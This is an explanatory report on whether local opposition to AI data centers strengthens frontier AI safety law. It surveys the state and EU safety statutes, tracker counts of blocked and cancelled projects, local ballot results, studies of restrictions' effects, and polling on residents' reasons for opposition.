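# Whether local resistance to data centers strengthens or weakens frontier AI safety regulation

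## What is being fought over, and what would count as stronger safety regulation?

A data center is a building full of servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies have built data centers for decades to host websites, store files and process payments. AI companies now want larger ones, which draw from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt of power. A gigawatt is roughly the average draw of 800,000 American homes.

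Since 2025, residents in many parts of the United States have fought data centers, mostly over power bills, water, noise and land. Some have persuaded their local government to adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to permits or construction. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, reports that at least 100 localities had adopted one by July 2026. Over the same period, three states passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. Many of the same companies own both the data centers and the models. But it is not obvious that a fight over one will produce better law on the other, because the two kinds of rule cover different things and mostly come from different governments.

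### Why AI models need such large buildings

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write, program, analyze images and do many other tasks. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers use computing power, or compute, on a model in two ways.

During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights a little after each batch, until the model predicts the data well. Further rounds of training then reward good answers. Training takes weeks or months, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to put the chips in one place or in a few closely linked places. Running the model to answer users is called inference. Each answer takes little compute, but requests arrive day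 and night from many people, and a company can spread that work over many buildings.

American state laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations of training compute, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A leading AI chip of 2023 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, so reaching the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and supporting equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts. The leading developers use well over 10^26 operations.

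Developers can train models wherever they find land and power, because users aren't waiting on the result. Serving models to users is slightly more tied to where people live, because distance adds delay, but the delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer. The same data center can also switch between training and serving, so a town that rejects one cannot know whether it has delayed a future model or extra capacity for an existing one.

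### Which government decides what

Siting rules determine whether, and on what terms, a facility may occupy a particular place. They include zoning, construction and environmental permits, electricity rates and water rights. A siting conflict is a dispute over a decision made under these rules. Frontier AI safety regulation is a separate body of binding rules on how developers test, secure, report on or release frontier models, intended to prevent catastrophic harm.

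Towns and counties hold most of the power over land use. They decide through zoning how each parcel may be used, and they can refuse a rezoning, attach conditions on noise or height, or pass a moratorium. State legislatures grant this power and can expand it or take it back. State agencies issue most air and water permits, often under federal statutes. In 2026, a New York executive order paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support, according to Brookings.

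In each state, a public utility commission sets the rates privately owned utilities may charge for electricity and decides how to divide the cost of new power plants and lines between a data center and other customers. It can make a project more expensive, but it does not decide how the land is used. A federal commission oversees wholesale power sales and most transmission across state lines.

Congress can override much of this through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" bars them from being stricter. Congress has set neither for frontier models. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, notes that the federal government does not regulate their development. Pending bills include a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the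 federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

For now, states write the American rules on model safety, and towns play little part. California's frontier law, SB 53, overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A California county can still reject a data center over its noise or water use.

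### The safety laws as they stand in December 2026

SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main duties apply from 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review. The text, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

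A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for such risks, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects its model weights from theft. It must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from models it uses only internally. All frontier developers, large or small, must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

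SB 53 lets developers write their own risk thresholds and lets the state punish them for ignoring those thresholds. It does not require permission to train or release a model, and it sets no maximum level of risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The approach is less reassuring to people who think a company might honestly follow a bad framework.

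New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate publishes, replaced the original text with one that repeats most of California's definitions nearly word for word. It adds a registration duty, a charge on large developers to cover the cost of supervising them, and a power for the new state office to require further reports. The act is not yet in force. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked against the state code in late October, still gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Registration has already opened, and the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General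 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Nearly all providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties under the Act. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, as The National Law Review notes.

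| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline to report a serious incident | Largest fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
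| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |

On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted a third state AI safety law, the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and framework duties start a year later. California, which already had SB 53, added two auditing laws in September 2026. One creates a state registry of AI auditors. The other, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent assessors that the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes as voluntary.

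### Four tests for "stronger"

"Stronger regulation" could mean almost anything that makes life harder for an AI company. Here it means a rule that passes four tests.

Stronger safety regulation has to cover how models are developed, not only the construction of data centers. New York's permit pause doesn't meet this standard, because a developer can build elsewhere and the pause doesn't limit which models it trains there or how. SB 53 does cover model development, including risks from models that a company has not released.

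Stronger regulation has to be legally binding. California's SB 813 does not require developers to hire an assessor, and a company's own safety pledge has no legal force unless a law gives it force. SB 53 is binding, but its maximum fine for one violation equals 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to its main duties. Vague wording can also weaken a binding rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and suggests that doubt about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason. Someone also has to be willing to enforce the rules in court. In November 2026, California's Attorney General filed a suit alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards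 (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Stronger safety regulation has to survive changes of government, lawsuits and the end of public attention. A one-year permit pause expires by design. SB 53 has no expiry date, but by its own terms it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a single act of Congress could end it. That is a real possibility, because *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

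Finally, the rule has to reach developers wherever they build, and the existing safety laws largely do. SB 53 identifies a developer by training compute and revenue, not by where its servers are. The RAISE Act covers a model that operates even partly in New York, and the EU rules apply to models placed on the EU market. A company that moves a training cluster from New York to Texas keeps its New York duties as long as New Yorkers can use the model. For this reason, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a de facto national standard. However, the RAISE Act does not cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely outside New York and never offers there, and how far California can police conduct in other states is partly a constitutional question.

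### Three claims, and the older conflicts that bear on them

The optimistic argument is that local resistance to data centers leads to AI regulation. Local opponents find one another, form national organizations and make national demands, which scholars of social movements call scale shift. Politicians then need something to offer angry voters, and limits on AI companies are an obvious candidate. The argument is weakest in assuming that voters' anger about data centers would lead to those limits. Congress could respond without regulating AI models by passing a law on electricity bills, such as the Ratepayer Protection Act, which advanced in the House in 2026.

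Others expect displacement, in which a project refused in one place is built in another. If the new place has weaker rules on pollution or power costs, resistance has moved the burden onto other people. Whether it has also weakened AI safety depends on the fourth test. Safety laws that apply wherever a company sells its AI lose little force when a data center moves to another state. They could lose more if it moves to a country that gives foreign regulators no access.

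The claim about division concerns the people who want AI restrained. Pause advocates want to halt or slow frontier development because they fear a catastrophe. Anti-AI groups oppose the technology or its buildout mainly over jobs, the environment, corporate power or culture. Both can join the same protest, but a group worried about the water supply may reasonably drop its opposition in exchange for a better cooling system, and a pause advocate gains nothing from that deal. The three claims are compatible, and each could hold in different places.

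The current fight is too recent to settle these questions. Conflicts over nuclear plants, waste sites and transmission lines ran for decades, so researchers can see which projects were cancelled, what happened to the rules and who held the power to decide afterwards. But these conflicts are imperfect guides. People who lived near a proposed reactor feared the reactor itself, so demanding safety at one site was close to demanding safer reactors everywhere. People who live near a data center mostly fear its effects on their bills and water, while the model inside could do damage anywhere. Developers can also choose the location of a training run more freely than the route of a transmission line, which must cross land between two fixed points. Finally, the siting conflicts people remember are the ones that grew, so a history based on them will make scale shift look more common than it was.

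## How large is the resistance, and does it stop projects?

No government agency counts the data centers that local opponents have stopped. The figures in the news come mostly from private trackers, whose staff search local press, government filings and petitions. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The total for all of 2025 was 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 were still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

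Other trackers count only cancellations. The news site Heatmap found that local opposition ended two American projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Fortune reports more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. The climate company Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

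| Period | Blocked or delayed, per Data Center Watch | Cancelled, per other trackers |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 projects, $98 billion | no figure |
| July–September 2025 | no figure | 7 (Relae) |
| All of 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 (Heatmap) |
| January–March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion | more than 20 (Fortune) |
| April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | no figure |
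| July–September 2026 | no figure | 16 projects, $64 billion (Relae) |

Opposition clearly stopped more projects in 2026 than in 2025, but their total value hasn't risen steadily. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth a total of $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*. The average was almost $5 billion per project, compared with about $1.5 billion a year later. A few giant proposals can therefore make one quarter look far worse for the industry than another.

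### What "blocked or delayed" means

The label "blocked or delayed" combines two quite different outcomes. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025, defines a project as blocked if the local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. A project is delayed if opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, it moves to the delayed list.

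Of the $64 billion in that report, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. More than half of the delayed sum came from one project, the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. The county had approved the rezoning, and opponents were fighting it in court. A $3 billion project in nearby Powhatan County stayed on the delayed list after the county approved it in October 2024, because it still needed a substation and power lines that opponents could contest.

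The blocked sum also depended on one project. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal west of Phoenix in May 2024, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counted the $14 billion as blocked.

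The dollar values are also uncertain because they are the sums that developers announced. An announced sum can cover several buildings put up over many years, and a developer can announce it long before securing tenants or power. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion for 2025, and the higher figure includes only projects with publicly disclosed values.

It is also hard to say what caused a delay. Data centers need grid connections, transformers, chips and financing, and any of these can be late. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape." Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction. The reasons included power constraints, equipment shortages and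 local opposition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, objects that such estimates take press releases at face value, and so count some buildings as delayed that were never likely to be finished on time.

Outright cancellations are a better measure of what opponents achieve. Relae counted 16 cancelled projects in the third quarter of 2026. Local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). If the trackers are roughly comparable, about a quarter to a third of the projects on the "blocked or delayed" list for early 2026 were cancelled.

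### Restrictions in 445 counties

A town can also pass a rule that applies to every future proposal. Brookings counted at least 100 localities with a moratorium by July 2026. *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, a 2026 study by Jason Miklian of the University of Oslo, covers 603 local restrictions in 445 counties, about one American county in seven, between January 2017 and October 2026. The two counts differ partly because Miklian includes restrictions other than moratoria and covers three more months.

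Of the 603 restrictions in Moratorium Nation, a public dataset, 534 date from 2026 and only 58 from 2025. Some of that increase may be an artifact of how the compilers collected the data. They did their systematic search between May and July 2026, when a current moratorium would have been easier to find than one that expired in 2023. They also marked 234 of the records as needing a check against the original source. These problems are unlikely to explain all of a ninefold rise in one year.

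To see what set off the restrictions, Miklian compiled an inventory of 2,191 data center projects from three public project databases and federal environmental records, merging entries that described the same development. He matched projects and restrictions by county. More than half of the counties that adopted a restriction, 256 of 445, had no recorded project. Another 147 had one by the month they acted. For the rest, the project came later or the dates were unclear.

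Among counties with a data center project, 27% adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of counties without one. They tended to do so soon after the project was announced. In an average month, about 0.1% of counties adopt their first restriction. In the six months beginning with a project's announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher than in counties where no project had been announced. After that, the difference shrank to less than half a point.

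The 256 counties without a project matter when measuring the size of the resistance, but a tracker that begins with disputed projects will miss them. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes the same trend of governments writing rules before any developer has applied. Developers may avoid those counties, and no tracker would record a cancellation.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

The clearest evidence of public opinion comes from the local ballot measures held on midterm election day. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 measures, and voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition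 to them, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones. The measures were spread over ten states, with 21 in Ohio (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Miklian counts 42 questions in eight states and reports that the industry lost all of them. His count differs mainly because it includes only questions specifically about data centers. Harwood's measure covered industrial development in general, and a Wisconsin measure, which passed, requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Leaving out these two measures reduces the number of states from ten to eight and removes the industry's only win.

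That leaves 39 measures on Ballotpedia's list, compared with 42 on Miklian's. Both lists have 13 votes in which residents rejected a proposal favorable to data centers, so the difference is in the number of restrictions that voters approved. Counting the four rezoning questions in Wilmington, Ohio, as a single measure therefore wouldn't explain it. Miklian probably found three measures that Ballotpedia missed or classified differently. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) refers to 13 states, perhaps because it includes votes from earlier in the year. Ballotpedia (2026) had recorded four of those earlier votes by August, and all four went against data centers. On any of these counts, the industry lost every question that was only about data centers.

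The side favoring restriction won between 60% and 88% of the vote, with a median of 77%. Of the 38 jurisdictions that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had backed Donald Trump in 2024. Restrictions won 80% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 65%.

However, these results come from places where resistance was already strong, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when a project is nearby or opponents have organized. Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were also advisory, so officials may ignore the results. National polls show opposition too, though less than the ballot results do. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

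Voters have also removed officials who approved projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it, Stanciuc reports. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters in 2024 replaced every council member who supported a proposed Amazon data center. After a recall in Cascade Locks, Oregon, in 2023, the new port board cancelled a $100 million project. Council members elsewhere who know of these cases have a reason to reject a project even if the law would let them approve it.

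### Statewide halts

A town's moratorium applies only within that town, so a statewide halt could matter much more. New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits, and her office presented the pause as the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers.

Maine would have had a longer pause on data center construction if Governor Janet Mills had not vetoed the legislature's bill. The state may soon get a pause anyway, because its incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for one, according to Ruddock. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that communities across the country turned to ballot measures after the veto.

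Until recently, Texas seemed unlikely to restrict data centers. Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits on 21 September 2026, then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. Hinojosa wants the moratorium to last until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc.

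Most of these restrictions are still only promises. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch, but few of the bills got as far as Maine's. A governor-elect who wants a moratorium may need the legislature's approval, and may settle for higher electricity charges on data centers instead.

### Do the restrictions stop construction?

Miklian tested whether restrictions keep data centers from being built, using the 898 projects for which he knew both the county and the month of announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 388 of them and cancelled 95. The other 415 were still in planning.

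He then identified the 110 projects that faced an early restriction, meaning that a government in the same county adopted one in the month the project was announced or the five months after. Construction had begun on 18 of these (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

Most of that 31-point gap comes from when the projects were announced, so it overstates how well early restrictions work. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, which gave them at most ten months to secure permits, power and financing and start digging. They had years to do this for many of the other projects. Even if restrictions had never stopped a project, one announced in 2023 would be far more likely to be under construction by now.

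The fair comparison is between projects announced in the same month. When Miklian compared projects this way, using a regression that also adjusted for reported power capacity, the gap in construction starts shrank to 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data fit a large effect, a small one or none. Only 15 of the 110 restricted projects have a full year of follow-up, and most of the others will not have one until 2027.

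This estimate may understate the effect on projects that a restriction actually covers, because Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, and a city's moratorium has no force outside the city. Only 39 of the 175 pairs of projects and restrictions in his data involve a rule adopted by a county, so some of the "restricted" projects were never subject to the rule. Others were exempt. For example, a pause in Independence, Missouri, explicitly exempted a project by the company Nebius, but Miklian still counts it as restricted. Excluding that project widens the gap slightly, to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

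Cancellations look more promising for opponents. Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 restricted projects (22%), compared with 71 of the 788 others in the sample (9%). Short follow-up cannot explain this difference, since recent projects have had less time to fail as well as less time to start. But the order of events weakens the case that restrictions caused the cancellations. The restriction came first in only eight of the 24. Six cancellations fell in the same month as the restriction, and the records date the other ten before it. A developer might have withdrawn because it saw a moratorium coming or because it couldn't get power, and the dates alone don't show which.

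### Why organized opposition made less difference than expected

Miklian found that restrictions had a larger effect in counties with no recorded opposition before the council acted, the reverse of what he expected. In those counties, one of 39 restricted projects had started construction, compared with 17 of 71 in counties with earlier opposition. After the same adjustments, the restriction made a difference of 20.2 points where there was no earlier opposition and 1.4 points where there was. The gap of 18.8 points has an interval of 6.7 to 31.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

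His own explanation is timing. A permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against, but it is already on file by the time they persuade the council, and many moratoria cover only new applications. In March 2026, for example, the council in Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days, but two projects already seeking permits continued under the old rules.

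This is plausible, and it would mean that early, quiet action by a council does more to stop a project than later protest. But other explanations are possible. People organize against projects that look real, so an announced project that never had a tenant or a power supply may attract no protest and also never break ground. That would produce the same pattern without any council action.

The measure of opposition is also weak. Miklian drew on four sources, and a project with "no recorded opposition" may have faced opposition that all four missed. When he had language models check 100 records from one of those sources against the text they cited, the text fully supported the named group in seven cases and partly supported it in ten. The result depends on one construction start among 39 projects, so reclassifying a few of those projects could change it a good deal.

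The study's abstract gives a stronger impression than its results justify. In it, Miklian writes that successful resisters most often acted in the first six months, but his timing analysis shows only when counties adopt restrictions. The 7.9-point estimate of those early restrictions' effect on whether projects stop is uncertain. He also describes a strong spillover from one county to its neighbors, but the estimate for neighbors that share an opposition group rests on five adoptions and its interval includes zero. Later in the paper he calls that test inconclusive. He suggests that local news coverage helps resistance succeed, but counties with and without coverage of the project adopted restrictions at almost the same rate (11 of 82 and 10 of 82). The abstract also refers to 42 rejected "data center proposals," but most of the 42 ballot questions were proposals to restrict data centers,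 and only six were binding votes on a specific permission or arrangement for a developer.

A project can also go ahead after a local board rejects it. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, turned down a rezoning for a $16 billion data center. The developer sued, and the township settled on terms that let the project proceed. Construction began within weeks of the vote, according to Fortune. A small township has little money to defend a zoning decision against a developer of that size, so its legal position can matter more than how strongly residents object. Under Data Center Watch's definitions, a project that is refused and then revived counts as delayed, so a project like Saline's could add $16 billion to the total of disrupted investment even while it is being built.

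### The buildout so far

Local resistance has not yet slowed construction nationally. *Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) found that American data center construction spending reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion for all of 2025. Work began on 116 projects in those six months. Construction Dive (2026), using data from the market research firm Cleanview, found that the number of planned and operating projects nearly tripled between March and August.

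Projects blocked by local opposition also amount to only 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending by the large technology companies, according to Fortune. The rating agency Moody's expects the six biggest spenders to invest $785 billion in 2026, and it considers the shortage of memory chips and other semiconductors a more pressing constraint than local opposition.

However, construction in 2026 is a poor measure of the effect of that year's resistance. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, after months or years of planning, so most projects now under construction were approved before the wave of restrictions. Data Center Watch listed 120 projects as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026, about as many as broke ground. If resistance reduces the number of data centers, rather than changing where companies put them, the first sign would be a fall in construction starts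 in 2027.

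## Why do people oppose data centers, and is AI safety among the reasons?

The November ballots show how people voted on data centers but not why. Their reasons determine which concession, if any, would end a dispute.

### How far opinion has moved

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data center for AI in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

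This hostility is recent. In Heatmap's August 2026 poll of 2,045 registered voters, 75% opposed a new data center near their home, up 33 points in a year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March.

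Measured opposition depends on how the question is worded. Annenberg found 49% opposed and Gallup found 71% in about the same weeks. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter chose that answer in the summer. Gallup's question mentioned AI, which may have raised opposition. The trend within each survey series is a safer guide than any single percentage.

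### The reasons people give

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills.

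Most of the remaining answers were about AI. Gallup put 14% of opponents under "negative views of AI" and 13% under specific AI concerns, but did not report how many gave both kinds of answer. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental footprint and also worries about catastrophic risks from AI, therefore estimates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

People cite AI as a concern much more often when pollsters list it as an option. For Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 1,000 adults selected everything they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. Energy or water prices came first, at 59%, followed by environmental harm at 50%. But 44% selected job losses from AI or automation, and 37% selected AI changing society for the worse.

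The two results are compatible. People shown a list are reminded of concerns they would not have raised themselves, while people asked an open question name what comes to mind first. Verasight also asked all respondents, including supporters. AI is probably a leading reason for a minority of opponents and a lesser concern for many more.

Another weakness of lists is that people tend to tick everything. Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters about six possible effects of data center construction, from electricity bills to noise, for the AI policy group ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026). Between 73% and 77% were concerned about each one, so the results barely rank them. Forcing people to choose works better. When the polling company Public First (2026) did this, people focused on resources and costs, and water use affected which data centers they would accept more than permanent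 jobs did.

The reason people sincerely give for opposing data centers may not be the original cause of their opposition. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares two Pew Research Center surveys, the second of which covered 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August.

| Share saying data centers are mostly bad for... | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
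|---|---|---|---|
| Life in the surrounding area | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax income for the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Opinion worsened on every item, including tax revenue, which is one of the main things developers offer a town. Some people may have turned against data centers after learning of a particular harm, while others may have turned against them first and then answered every question about them negatively.

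### What people write on Reddit and say at hearings

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied what people write about data centers on Reddit, a large discussion site, without being prompted by a pollster. They searched for "data center" and similar phrases. After removing irrelevant posts and posts without comments, they had 798 posts and 102,328 comments, the latest from January 2026.

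Two reviewers labeled 300 of the posts as favorable, opposed or neutral. The researchers tested four language models against those labels and used the best one, DeepSeek v3.1, to label the whole set. Agreement was 0.66 between the model and the reviewers and 0.79 between the two reviewers, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model classified 246 posts as opposed, 96 as favorable and the other 456 as neutral.

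To find the reasons, the researchers had the model explain each label in a sentence or two, then used software to group the explanations by meaning. Among the opposed posts, 43% were mainly about water and power use. Another 34% were about secrecy and disputed approvals, such as a provincial government trying to attract a 400-megawatt data center while warning residents of blackouts. Calls for a pause made up 13%, and 8% were about who benefits and who pays.

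None of the four themes is about AI itself, and "AI" is not among the ten leading terms for any of them, but the method could easily have missed complaints about AI. The researchers instructed the model to count complaints about resources, money and health as opposition, but gave no equivalent instruction for complaints about AI. The grouping used the model's short explanations, not the posts themselves. The term ranking also favors words concentrated in one theme, so a word that appears throughout the collection can rank low. The researchers do not report how often posts mention AI, and they caution that Reddit users are not representative of affected communities.

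The posts that attracted the most attention were about Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a national pause on data center construction. But the leading phrases in comments under posts opposing data centers were mostly about power plants and cooling systems. People may therefore rally behind a national demand while citing water and electricity to argue for it.

People who speak at public hearings usually live nearby, but they are an unusual group, because homeowners with free time and a property interest have an outsized influence on land-use decisions. Miklian cites a 2026 study by Reece and colleagues, which found that residents who speak at public meetings tend to be less supportive of data centers than local officials. The finding doesn't show how many of these residents mention AI.

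### Do data centers stand in for AI?

Some researchers think the stated reasons hide a larger one. UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), which draws on surveys of more than 7,300 Americans since June, concludes that people judging a data center are really judging the AI industry. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, told a public radio station that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

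Their main evidence is an experiment described in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026). The institute randomly assigned 809 adults to consider one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. Respondents liked warehouses most and landfills least, and preferred the nuclear plant to the data center. They also rated data center developers as the most likely to break promises and harm the community to get ahead.

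But the experiment supports an explanation based on local costs and benefits at least as well. Willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether people expected it to benefit their town, and they expected the least benefit from data centers. One in three people considering a warehouse brought up jobs without prompting, always favorably. Only 15% of those considering a data center did so, and a fifth of those mentions were skeptical. People could oppose data centers because they use local land and power but employ few people, without any hidden motive.

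The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because a data center differs from a warehouse in its jobs, power use and water use as well as its association with AI. A cleaner test would describe the same building to everyone, but tell half of them that it would run AI and the other half that it would host ordinary websites. Masley discusses a poll that comes close to this test, in which an "AI data center" was clearly less popular than a "traditional data center." He points out that people may assume, often correctly, that AI data centers are much larger. The traditional data center was still much less popular than other kinds of buildings, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

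Another argument for the stand-in theory is that opposition isn't limited to people who live near data centers. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near one. In an April poll, Pew found that living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views, according to *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Axios, 2026). These findings reveal little about people's motives, though, because pollsters mostly ask about a hypothetical data center nearby, and someone can object to that over water or bills without living near a real one.

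Masley argues that the reasons people give for opposing data centers are mostly their real ones. In his view, years of news stories about water and electricity, many of them misleading, persuaded people that data centers harm the places that host them. As construction spread, more people found that their own community was considering one. He argues that voters are not using data centers to punish technology companies, because they would then also dislike those companies and their other buildings. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular.

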